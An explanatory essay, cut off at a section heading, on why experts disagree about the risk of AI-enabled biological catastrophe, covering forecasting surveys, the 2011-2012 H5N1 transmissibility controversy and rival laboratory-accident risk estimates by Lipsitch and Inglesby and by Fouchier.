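# Why specialists and generalists disagree about AI-enabled biological catastrophe

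## What is being estimated, and who counts as a specialist?

An AI-enabled biological catastrophe would be a deadly epidemic that someone caused with the help of an AI system, on purpose or by accident. The concern is that AI could give many people the knowledge and guidance that only years of laboratory training used to provide. Governments, AI companies and research groups want to know how likely such an epidemic is. None has happened, so they have no past cases to count and have turned to the judgment of virologists, biosecurity experts (people who study accidental and deliberate biological harm and how to prevent it), AI researchers and professional forecasters.

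Estimates of the risk vary widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 77 people estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in a single year. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median specialist in biological risk put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen a hundred times higher than the median superforecaster did. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on short-run questions.

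Training and professional position may partly explain gaps like these, but people who seem to disagree about "the risk" have often estimated different things.

### Accidents, attacks and the size of an epidemic

A human-caused epidemic begins when people release a pathogen, either a natural strain from a freezer or one altered in a laboratory. Writers set different minimum sizes for an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts an outbreak as an epidemic if a transmissible pathogen causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Covid-19 and the 2009 swine flu were both large enough. The 2001 anthrax letters do not count because they killed five people and anthrax hardly ever spreads between people. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) uses a much broader concept, "biorisk", which also includes harm to animals and the environment.

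The release can be an attack or an accident, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Estimating the chance of an accident requires knowing how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and how often containment fails. Estimating the chance of an attack also requires knowing who would want to carry one out and whether they could.

Some cases fall between accident and attack. Righetti lists the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk among accidental releases, though the anthrax came from a Soviet weapons programme. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to Covid-19, says he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program". Parry and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting accidents and attacks together as "human-caused". The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked separate questions about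 laboratory escapes and weapons. Since nobody may ever learn how an outbreak began, they planned to have a panel of experts judge each one. If the panel saw a 30% chance of a laboratory escape, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event.

### Four questions that sound alike

Much of the evidence on what qualified people believe comes from four surveys. In 2015, Boddie, Watson and colleagues examined the likelihood of a large biological attack in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*. The US government had by then paused funding for some influenza research and wanted the risks of that research assessed. The second survey was the 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2025 the institute surveyed biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters specifically about AI, and published the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy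 of safeguards*. The survey by Parry and colleagues followed late that year.

| Survey | Event | Cause | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boddie and colleagues, 2015 | A large attack with a biological weapon | Attack only | Ten years |
| 2022 tournament, in Williams | A pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | Separate questions for engineered and other pathogens | Up to 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | An epidemic kills more than 100,000 people | Human-caused | The year 2028 |
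| Parry and colleagues, late 2025 | An outbreak causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Accident or attack | The year 2028 |

One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, some 800 times the 2025 surveys' threshold of 100,000 deaths. Covid-19 passed 100,000 deaths within months but never came near 80 million. An outbreak that kills fewer than 100,000 people also counts in those surveys if it causes $1 trillion in damage, for example by shutting down trade and travel.

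Other forecasts define the event differently. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks about an engineered organism that causes widespread disease before 2030. It includes diseases of animals and plants but excludes a natural virus that leaks from a laboratory. *Видання Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers about AI-related catastrophes, biological or not, with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The death threshold is ten times as high as in the late-2025 survey, and the damage threshold is a tenth as high.

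Differently worded questions can produce very different forecasts from the same beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that each year carries a 1% chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. She also thinks that one in five of these epidemics would be an attack, and that one in a hundred would kill more than 1% of humanity. She would then put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 1%, the chance of an attack on that scale within ten years at about 2%, and the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 1% of humanity at 0.01%. Her highest figure is 200 times her lowest.

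Looser statements mislead in the same way. *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2024, collected anonymous remarks from specialists to show where they differed. Two of the specialists could both be right, even though one said that AI might really accelerate biological risk and the other doubted that AI was as big a deal in biosecurity as in other areas.

Still, wording cannot explain the spread that Parry and colleagues found, because all 77 people answered the same question.

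### Where AI enters the estimate

None of the four events in the table has to involve AI. For example, an outbreak in 2028 that began with a torn glove and involved no AI would count for Parry and colleagues if it grew large enough. A baseline forecast of such an event is therefore not a forecast of AI-enabled catastrophe, though readers can easily mistake it for one.

The 2025 surveys include AI through conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that some other event has happened. The AI systems in question are mostly language models, such as Claude or GPT. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance of an epidemic in 2028 as things stood. It then asked what the chance would be if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The difference between the two answers is the closest the survey comes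 to estimating what AI adds to the risk.

Uplift, a narrower idea, is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. An author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks that the novice could not otherwise do. To find out, the author and a research group, Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with language models or a group with only the internet. The comparison group matters because advice that a search engine would have found just as easily is not uplift. Uplift on a laboratory task is not a probability of an epidemic, because someone must also want to cause harm, avoid being caught and release something that spreads.

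### Three bodies of knowledge

A judgment about AI-enabled epidemics draws on three bodies of knowledge, and very few people have command of them all.

Virologists and other laboratory biologists know what equipment and time the work requires, how it fails, and what tacit knowledge people have to pick up by practice rather than from instructions. AI researchers know what the systems can do and how fast they improve. A biologist can easily misjudge that pace. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, including superforecasters, expected language models to match the top virology team only after 2030, but a model could already do so in 2025.

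The remaining body of knowledge, about who would want to cause an epidemic, is probably the thinnest. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, noted how little analysis there was of the people who might misuse biology, even as policymakers treated bioterrorism as an imminent danger. The gap has not closed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic, which makes Claude, as admitting to "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because governments restrict the information. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else holds people back.

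Righetti's model shows how these kinds of knowledge combine. He considers a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. To estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic, he starts with the number of people at various levels of training. He then estimates what share could do the laboratory work, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, and how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and multiplies the results. Suppose two careful people differ by a factor of three on each of the five quantities, which is not much when the evidence is this poor. If all five differences push the estimate in the same direction, their final answers will differ by a factor of 243. Reasonable people who disagree only modestly on each quantity can therefore end up as far apart as the groups Parry and colleagues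 studied.

Conditional forecasts make it easier to see which body of knowledge a disagreement comes from. Write C for the event that AI reaches some capability and E for the epidemic:

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose a virologist and an AI researcher agree that the chance of an epidemic is 2% with the capability and 0.4% without it. The virologist thinks the capability has a 25% chance of arriving in time, so her overall estimate is 0.8%. The AI researcher puts that chance at 75%, which gives an overall estimate of 1.6%. The second estimate is twice the first entirely because they disagree about how likely the AI capability is to arrive in time.

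A specialist has trained or works in a field that the question depends on, while a generalist judges the question from outside that field. The same person can be both within one estimate, as the virologist in this example is a specialist about E and a generalist about C. Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist, is candid about this in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), where she mentions an AI researcher who put the chance of human extinction above 10% and says she does not know whether that is accurate. Some people's careers span AI and biology. Richard Moulange, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed on its podcast, has a doctorate in biostatistical machine learning and works on AI and biosecurity policy. He is deeply worried, but one of the dangers he describes is AI helping a state such as Russia, which is a very different scenario from a novice using a chatbot.

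Survey organisers have differed on who counts as an expert. The 2022 tournament had 14 experts on biological risk, eight of them graduate students. Its organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the 14 as representative of the field. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts for its 2025 survey. Of these, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. The institute did not sort them by knowledge of AI.

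A 2026 study from the German-speaking countries, *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, set formal criteria for who counted as an expert: an advanced degree or long practical experience, several publications, and standing among peers. Although the study covered AI, the researchers chose specialists in biosafety and biosecurity and deliberately left out specialists in the other technologies discussed. "Expert opinion" on AI and biology has often meant the opinion of biology specialists.

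### Facts, probabilities and acceptable risk

Even when people answer the same question, they can disagree about different kinds of things, including facts. In Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, two specialists estimated how many Americans now have the means to misuse viral genomes. Their estimates ranged from tens of thousands to fewer than a hundred. A good enough survey of laboratories and their staff could show which was closer, though nobody has done one.

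Other disagreements are about probabilities, and they can persist even when people agree on every recorded fact. A forecaster usually starts from a reference class, the set of past cases that seem most like the event in question, and works out how often the event occurred among them. The choice of cases can determine the estimate. Williams reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not agree on whether to count only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons or to include attempts and suspected uses as well. Most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the weapons questions. An event that has never happened can still happen, so each forecaster then had to decide how far above zero to go, with little historical evidence to guide the choice.

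People can also agree on the probability and disagree about whether it is acceptable. Righetti compares his estimates with the $100 billion in damage that OpenAI uses to define "severe harm", but leaves it to others to decide what is acceptable. A threshold like that is a choice about how much harm to tolerate, so no experiment could show it to be mistaken.

In practice, the kinds of disagreement overlap. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggested to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of language models' training data, which would make the models less useful for some research but much harder to misuse. "I suspect that trade off is worth it," he said. His view combines a forecast about misuse with a judgment about what research is worth giving up to prevent it, so a vaccine researcher could accept the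 forecast and still reject the trade-off.

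## What did experts disagree about when the H5N1 papers appeared?

Biologists argued publicly about a possible catastrophe well before anyone asked them about language models. In 2011 two laboratories found that H5N1, a bird flu virus, could become able to spread between mammals. For more than a year afterwards, virologists, epidemiologists and biosecurity experts disagreed about how dangerous the finding was and what to do with it. Most of them signed their views, so readers can match those opinions to names, fields and employers, which survey totals do not allow.

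### From Malta to the moratorium

H5N1 circulates in birds and rarely infects people. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread between people. They worked separately, with ferrets, which respond to flu much as humans do. Each concluded that such viruses could become able to spread through the air between mammals. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which the immunologist Anthony Fauci directed, paid for both studies.

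Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) quotes him as calling the experiment "stupid" and the result "very bad news". He also described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By then he had a paper on its way to *Science*, and Kawaoka had one on its way to *Nature*.

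The manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff, who took their concerns to the health department. The department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, gives this account in *H5N1*. Members spent hundreds of hours on the two papers, all in private. On 20 December 2011 the government announced their advice that the journals should print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

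The advice was not binding, but it had no precedent in the life sciences. In 2005 the board considered making a similar request over the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus but decided against it, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. The editors of both journals wanted the government to find a way to share the missing details with flu researchers who needed them.

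The argument soon moved from whether the work should be published to whether it should be done at all. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. In their letter, they defended the safety of the two studies and said that scientists needed time to explain the benefits. Fouchier, who started the initiative with Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre of Mount Sinai in New York, admitted that they feared the government would otherwise step in. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said in an interview reported in CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

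The moratorium was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, some of them directly involved in the research. The group preferred full publication and asked for the moratorium to continue while authorities reviewed laboratory safety. The NSABB reversed its advice in March, and the papers appeared in May and June. The moratorium was still in place in October, when the journal *mBio* printed five commentaries on whether to restart the experiments.

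Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who edited *mBio* and sat on the NSABB, thought that more experiments could not settle the matter in time to help. In *The H5N1 Manuscript Redaction Controversy*, Casadevall and Shenk (2012) attributed much of the dispute to "differences in beliefs, principles, and judgment calls". That fairly describes the choice about publication, but several of the underlying questions were factual, and people often argued about one question while they had another in mind.

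### Ferrets and people

Fouchier's remarks in Malta suggested a virus that was both highly contagious and deadly. According to Swazo (2013), in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he later said that the virus spread less readily than the 2009 pandemic flu and that ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. Some infectious disease specialists on the NSABB did not think this changed the balance of risk, because the virus could still infect a new kind of host by a new route. The participants in Geneva added that neither study was designed to measure how contagious or how deadly the viruses were.

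Nobody could test the viruses on people, so estimates of the danger depended on how well results in ferrets applied to humans. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, argued that a virus that had adapted to ferrets might well have become weaker in humans. Vaccine makers had long relied on that effect. Robert Webster, a flu virologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, was more worried. He wrote that H5N1 usually makes ferrets less ill than it makes people, so results in ferrets could just as easily understate the danger.

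Paul Keim, the geneticist who chaired the NSABB, told CIDRAP News that nobody knew exactly how dangerous the results were, only that they were heading in a very dangerous direction. He and Racaniello could have agreed about the ferret experiments and still disagreed about publication, because Keim wanted evidence of safety before anyone published the details, while Racaniello wanted evidence of danger before anyone restricted the science.

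### The missing mild cases

By early 2012 the WHO had counted 583 people in hospital with confirmed H5N1, of whom 344 had died, a fatality rate of 59%. Peter Palese, a flu virologist at Mount Sinai, objected that the count included only the severely ill, because people with few symptoms would never have seen a doctor. He and his colleagues estimated from antibody studies that 1% to 2% of people exposed to the virus had been infected, which would make the true rate far lower. Nicholas Kelley and Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and a member of the NSABB, replied that the antibody evidence was consistent with a fatality rate of 30% to 80%.

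If doctors had missed 100 mild infections for every case they recorded, the same 344 deaths would give a fatality rate of about 0.6%. A pandemic virus with that fatality rate would still have killed about 14 million people if it had infected a third of the world's 7 billion. So if Palese was right, the worst case was much smaller than the recorded cases suggested, but still large. The natural virus's fatality rate also didn't show how deadly a laboratory strain would be.

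At a New York panel in early February 2012, Osterholm called one of Palese's papers "propaganda" and told him that he did not represent mainstream opinion among flu experts. Scientific American's *Schism over H5N1 Avian Flu Research Leaks Out* reports the accusation and includes several later corrections to its wording. Osterholm said that many of the world's best flu specialists agreed with him. Racaniello, on the same panel, said that all the virologists he knew disagreed, but neither man gave a count.

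Casadevall and Shenk (2012), in *Mammalian-Transmissible H5N1 Virus*, were more useful on this point than either camp. They saw a disagreement about the tools epidemiologists use to tell infection from disease, and noted that both sides wanted better data. There was a clearer way to answer this question than any other in the dispute.

### What an attacker would gain

The NSABB argued for withholding details because they could be misused. In January 2012, 22 of its members wrote that full publication would help "some person, organization, or government" to develop similar viruses for harm (reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013). Keim thought a bioterrorist attack with such a virus improbable, but he worried that someone could release a strain that did not exist in nature and that it would then evolve further.

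Racaniello replied that a list of genetic changes is a long way from a weapon. He argued that repeating the work would also take advanced laboratory skills, and that a virus of uncertain lethality would be a poor choice for terrorists. The board had assumed that the work would be much easier to repeat. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, former members recall a concern that anyone with basic skills in molecular biology and virology could use the information. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much tacit knowledge the work required, a question that is also central to the later argument about chatbots. In 2012 neither side could cite an experiment to support its view.

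Some experts also objected that withholding the details would not work. The Geneva participants thought that knowledgeable scientists could easily infer what was missing, since the methods were not new, and saw no practical way to share the details with some laboratories and not others. People at the New York panel guessed that 250 to 1,000 people had already seen one of the full manuscripts. Keim accepted that the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear weapons had, but he wanted a delay to give work on vaccines and drugs a head start.

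This is the better reply to the objection, because even temporary secrecy can be worthwhile. But it depends on someone using the extra time. Keim's critics could fairly ask what vaccine makers would do in those months that they were not already doing, particularly if the people tracking the virus lacked the details.

### Leaks

The board at first worried more about misuse than accidents, according to the review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Other critics put accidents first. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told PBS NewsHour's *Experts Weigh in on Bird Flu Research* (2012) that the primary risks were a laboratory worker accidentally catching the virus and infecting others, which had many precedents, and a disgruntled worker releasing it on purpose. He cited the 2001 anthrax letters as an example of deliberate release. He wanted the work confined to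 the most secure laboratories, with a national or international body reviewing each project beforehand.

Both teams had worked at an enhanced version of biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. Osterholm pointed out that many of the agents in level 4 laboratories are deadly but could not spread around the world as flu can. He said at the New York panel that an escape of smallpox would not concern him, because health workers could contain it with vaccine, but "with influenza, once it's out, it's everywhere." Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and his colleague Barry Bloom likewise said that a release that threatened Boston would also threaten Bangkok. In *Rethinking Biosafety in Research on Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2012), they wrote that these viruses, if they escaped, might be a greater danger to the public than any other infectious agent then under study.

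Racaniello answered that scientists had done dangerous work at level 3 for years without a disaster. Fouchier later added that containment is layered so that one failure does not release a virus, and that his staff were vaccinated against H5N1 and had antiviral drugs and quarantine wards available. He also said that no major human outbreak had come from a laboratory in more than a century of research on dangerous pathogens. His critics disputed that history. They also argued that a good safety record with pathogens that barely spread between people offers little reassurance about one that might spread everywhere. Experts went on to argue over numerical estimates of how often accidents occur and how likely one is to start a pandemic.

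Stricter containment could also hold back research. Casadevall and Shenk warned that level 4 laboratories were few and already busy, so moving the work there would leave some flu research, and perhaps some vaccine work, undone. Michael Hanna and Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan and another NSABB member, still argued for level 4, while García-Sastre argued for staying at level 3. National biosafety regulators assessing the same kind of virus were split too. Canada required level 4, while the Dutch advisory commission on genetic modification judged Fouchier's existing conditions adequate.

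### What the work was good for

Nearly everyone accepted that the main finding had some value. Keim said that some people had come to believe H5N1 would never adapt to humans because it had not done so in 15 years, and that the two teams had shown it could. García-Sastre noted that many flu virologists had thought such viruses might be structurally unfit to spread between mammals. The board wanted the conclusion published and doubted only that the details added much.

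In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) claimed that the details would help health authorities watch for dangerous strains in birds, choose candidate viruses for vaccines and judge how likely H5N1 was to adapt. They admitted that basic research might have no immediate application. Their strongest argument was about cause and effect. Fouchier developed it two years later, saying that comparing viruses from nature can suggest that a genetic change matters, but that in most cases only an experiment that adds the change can prove it.

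Keim doubted the benefit for surveillance. The 2009 pandemic flu had spread worldwide too fast to contain, and he saw no reason to think a list of warning signs would have stopped H5N1. Casadevall and Shenk (2012), in *The H5N1 Moratorium Controversy and Debate*, also had doubts. They thought an early warning might lead officials to cull flocks or order vaccine, but noted that monitoring of birds was patchy. They asked whether safer methods could supply the same information, and said nobody had adequately answered.

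Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist known for his work on HIV, pressed the point about vaccines more than a decade later in *Chilled Virology*. He searched a medical database for papers on H5N1 and vaccines from 1997 to 2011 and found 1,384, all from before the two studies appeared. The search shows that vaccine research did not need the two studies to begin, but not whether their results improved later research.

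So the disputes over benefits and risks were both mostly about what the experiments added to other research. Lipsitch put this most clearly in 2014, when he described the choice as one between a portfolio of flu research that included these experiments and one in which the money went to safer work.

### Who stood where

| Person | Field | Position | Connection to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier | Flu virology | Publish in full, resume experiments | Led the Rotterdam study |
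| Kawaoka | Flu virology | Publish in full, resume experiments | Led the Wisconsin study |
| Palese | Flu virology | Fears overblown | Same school as the holder of the main NIAID award |
| Racaniello | Virology | Publish in full, level 3 is safe | Author of neither study |
| Webster | Flu virology | Withhold details | Signed the moratorium letter, helped the NSABB |
| Imperiale | Virology | Withhold details, use level 4 | NSABB member |
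| Wain-Hobson | Virology | Benefits do not justify the risk | Author of neither study |
| Casadevall | Microbiology | Withhold details, need not yet shown | NSABB member |
| Ebright | Molecular biology | Highest containment, review beforehand | Author of neither study |
| Fauci | Immunology | Risk worth taking, but extend the moratorium | Head of the institute that paid |
| Osterholm | Epidemiology | Withhold details | NSABB member |
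| Lipsitch | Epidemiology | Weigh risks and benefits first | Author of neither study |
| Inglesby | Medicine and biosecurity | Do not make such viruses | Head of a biosecurity centre |

Thomas Inglesby's entry is based on the position of the Center for Biosecurity, which he directed. The online timeline *H5N1* dates the Center's statement against creating a transmissible H5N1 to 15 December 2011, five days before the government announced the NSABB's advice.

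Racaniello told PBS NewsHour that most virologists thought the experiments were not exceptionally dangerous, and that those who disagreed were people who did not understand the science and a "bioterror-industrial complex" that lived off government money. The table gives him some support. It includes epidemiologists and biosecurity experts, but the only four people who wanted the work to go ahead as before were virologists.

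Webster is the hardest case for him to explain. Webster had led many studies of H5N1 and clearly understood flu, yet he argued in *mBio* that the details should not be published because the risks outweighed the benefits, as CIDRAP News' *Experts continue to clash over NSABB recommendation* (2012) reports. Even so, he called both manuscripts major contributions, and he feared that a biosafety level 4 rule would shut out scientists in countries where H5N1 was common in poultry.

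The NSABB's membership also conflicts with the simple story. The board voted unanimously to withhold details, and the 22 people who signed its explanation included at least four virologists: Imperiale, Kenneth Berns, Lynn Enquist and Stanley Lemon. But none of the four had built a career on influenza, so a narrower version of Racaniello's claim could still be true, in which flu virologists were mostly calm and other virologists were divided.

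The 39 signatures on the moratorium letter, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), are not a test of that version, because people signed for different reasons. The signatories included both Palese, who thought the fears were overblown, and Webster, whom the NSABB thanked for contributing substantially to its explanation. No NSABB member signed.

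Fauci was also an exception to the pattern, because he defended the research early although he was not a virologist by training. In *A flu virus risk worth taking* (Washington Post, 30 December 2011), he, Gary Nabel and Francis Collins argued that the research was worth its risks, but supported limits on who could see the details. By October 2012 he was more cautious about timing. In *Research on Highly Pathogenic H5N1 Influenza Virus*, Fauci (2012) wanted the moratorium to continue until the government had settled why such experiments were needed and how to report them.

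### Money and reputation

Among the defenders, field and funding overlap too closely to separate their effects using the 2012 record. Fouchier and Kawaoka had their own papers at stake. Swazo traces the money for both studies to an NIAID award that García-Sastre led at Mount Sinai, where Palese also worked. Murdock and Koepsell mention Fouchier's patents and the career rewards of publishing in a famous journal. Fauci's institute had funded the studies, and he sat on the NSABB as a non-voting member. Ehrlich thought an agency in that position had an inherent conflict of interest and should play a limited part in such reviews.

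The defenders may still have been right. The people with the most to lose from a halt also knew the most about the viruses, so their confidence could have come from expertise, self-interest or both. Racaniello defended both studies as firmly as anyone, though he was not an author of either. Critics also had reputations to protect, particularly the board members whose unprecedented advice was under attack, and some critics made their living from biosecurity.

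Funding may also have affected who spoke. Wain-Hobson says that more than one American virologist feared criticising the work after the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the field's largest funder, publicly endorsed it. If he is right, the public record makes virologists look less worried than they were. But his evidence is private conversation, and Webster did publish his objections a month after the Post article.

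Access to the manuscripts explains at most part of the disagreement, because the board members and the Geneva participants had all read the full papers and the two groups still reached different conclusions. Most commentators had not read them. Racaniello himself told NPR (2012) that "we know little because it hasn't been published". Ehrlich blamed the secrecy for many ill-founded assumptions, which board members could not correct without breaking their promise of confidentiality. The Geneva participants, who favoured publication, included the researchers and people from public health, and their task was to find a practical solution rather than to debate the wider issues.

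### The rival statements of 2014

The camps formed organised groups in the summer of 2014, after accidents at US government laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group, which Lipsitch helped to found, called on scientists to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had quantified the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose founders included Racaniello and the virologist Paul Duprex, declared that laboratories could do such research safely. By a rough count, epidemiologists and biosecurity experts were prominent among the Cambridge group's early signatories, and working virologists were prominent among those of Scientists for Science. Because people chose whether to sign, the lists don't show what share of any field agreed with either group.

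In December 2014, soon after the US government had paused funding for some of the research, *Gain-of-function experiments* (Duprex, Fouchier and colleagues, 2014) collected five experts' answers to the same questions. Of the three virologists, Duprex and Fouchier considered existing containment sufficient. Imperiale was less sure. He cited the recent accidents and asked what might happen in laboratories with lower standards, but he also found the government's wording too subjective and disliked a pause with no end date. Lipsitch called the pause long overdue. David Relman, a microbiologist who had served on the NSABB, said that he too had begun his career studying pathogens. He would allow some experiments that gave a mild agent new properties, if the benefits were substantial, but thought it unnecessarily risky to create a highly contagious and deadly organism that did not exist in nature.

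## How did the same accident records give such different risks?

Two months after the funding pause began, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) published *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, which estimated the risk of an accident. Fouchier responded the following month with his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Both estimates started from the same US records of laboratory infections and multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that it then spreads.

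Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on transmissible bird flu had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier estimated that an infection would spread from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Both sides published every step of their calculations in *mBio*, so readers can see where they differ.

### From four infections to a pandemic

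The records came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects accident reports from laboratories that hold select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates. From 2004 to 2010, an average of 292 laboratories a year held them, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. Staff caught 11 infections in that time, four of them at biosafety level 3.

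Lipsitch and Inglesby divided four by 2,044 and got 0.2% per laboratory-year. They called this a minimum, because the 2,044 years also included laboratories at levels 2 and 4. The CDC had not published the figure for level 3 alone, which would be smaller and give a higher rate.

For the chance of spread they turned to models of what happens after a worker catches a transmissible flu virus. One simulation put the chance that the infection would escape control at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. The rest is multiplication:

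0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year

0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory-year, which they rounded to 0.1%

They also used records from NIAID's level 3 laboratories, where staff caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. That is about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work. Assuming the same chances of spread, this rate gives a risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

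The low end of their estimated death toll is about ten times too low, though this error doesn't affect the probabilities. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past flu pandemics had, and would kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The article gives the toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but 24% of 7 billion people, at a fatality rate of 1%, is about 17 million deaths. The article's lowest expected toll, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, also requires a pandemic that kills about 20 million, since 0.01% of 2 million is only 200. *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, a review by Rozell from outside the field, repeated both the 2 million and the 2,000, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, then quoted Rozell.

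Lipsitch and Inglesby offered their calculation as an illustration and listed reasons why it might be too high. For example, the laboratories doing this work had better containment than ordinary biosafety level 3 laboratories, and their staff might have vaccines and antiviral drugs. Fouchier estimated the size of most of these effects.

### Thirty-three billion years

Rozell reports that when Lipsitch presented the figures at a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier said he would "prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". In his published reply, Fouchier objected that a national average took no account of how his laboratory worked. His staff in Rotterdam handled the viruses through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, and worked in pairs when handling animals. The laboratory also used vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine.

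He also noticed that none of the 11 infections in the CDC records involved a virus, so he took the rate of viral infection to be less than one in the whole record. He counted people rather than laboratories, and since about 10,000 people a year had access to select agents, the record covered 70,000 person-years. He then lowered his estimate of the chance of infection, followed by his estimate of the chance of spread.

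| Step | Fouchier's reason | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection: starting rate | No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | | 1 in 70,000 per person-year |
| Equipment and training | Airtight cabinets, protective clothing, experienced staff, work in pairs | 0.1 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | Flu vaccine prevents about 65% of infections | 0.35 | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drug | Early treatment prevents about 80% | 0.2 | 1 in 10 million |
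| Spread: starting chance | Models of a pandemic virus in the general population | | 5% to 60% |
| Less virus given off | The infected worker has had the vaccine and the drug | 0.01 | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine | One contact or none, instead of about 100 | 0.01 | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
| Lower transmissibility | The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 0.5 | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

Multiplying a 1 in 10 million chance of infection by a 0.003% chance of spread gives 3 in a trillion per person-year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the chance of an infection there that spread was 3 in 100 billion per year, or once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, given that the Earth is 5 billion years old.

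Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is roughly 3 million to 30 million times higher than Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years, which is the top of his range. Comparing the two low ends, or the two high ends, gives a gap of about 40 million times. The two sides differed by a factor of about 2,000 on the chance of infection and 20,000 on the chance of spread, which multiply to about 40 million.

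Some of Fouchier's reductions had better support than others. He took two of them, for the vaccine and the drug, directly from published efficacy figures, and together they cut the risk 14-fold. He largely had to judge four others himself (10, 100, 100 and 2), and these cut it 200,000-fold. He cited earlier studies for the first factor of 100, and he admitted that nobody had an exact figure for the equipment and training.

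Another factor of 14 came from his starting point. He counted no infections instead of four, and treated zero as fewer than one, which lowered the rate fourfold. He also counted people instead of laboratories, which lowered it by a further factor of 3.4, because the average laboratory in the records had 34 people with access and his had ten. Counting people is reasonable only if people with access spend similar amounts of time in the laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out in their reply that this is not so.

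### What a clean record can show

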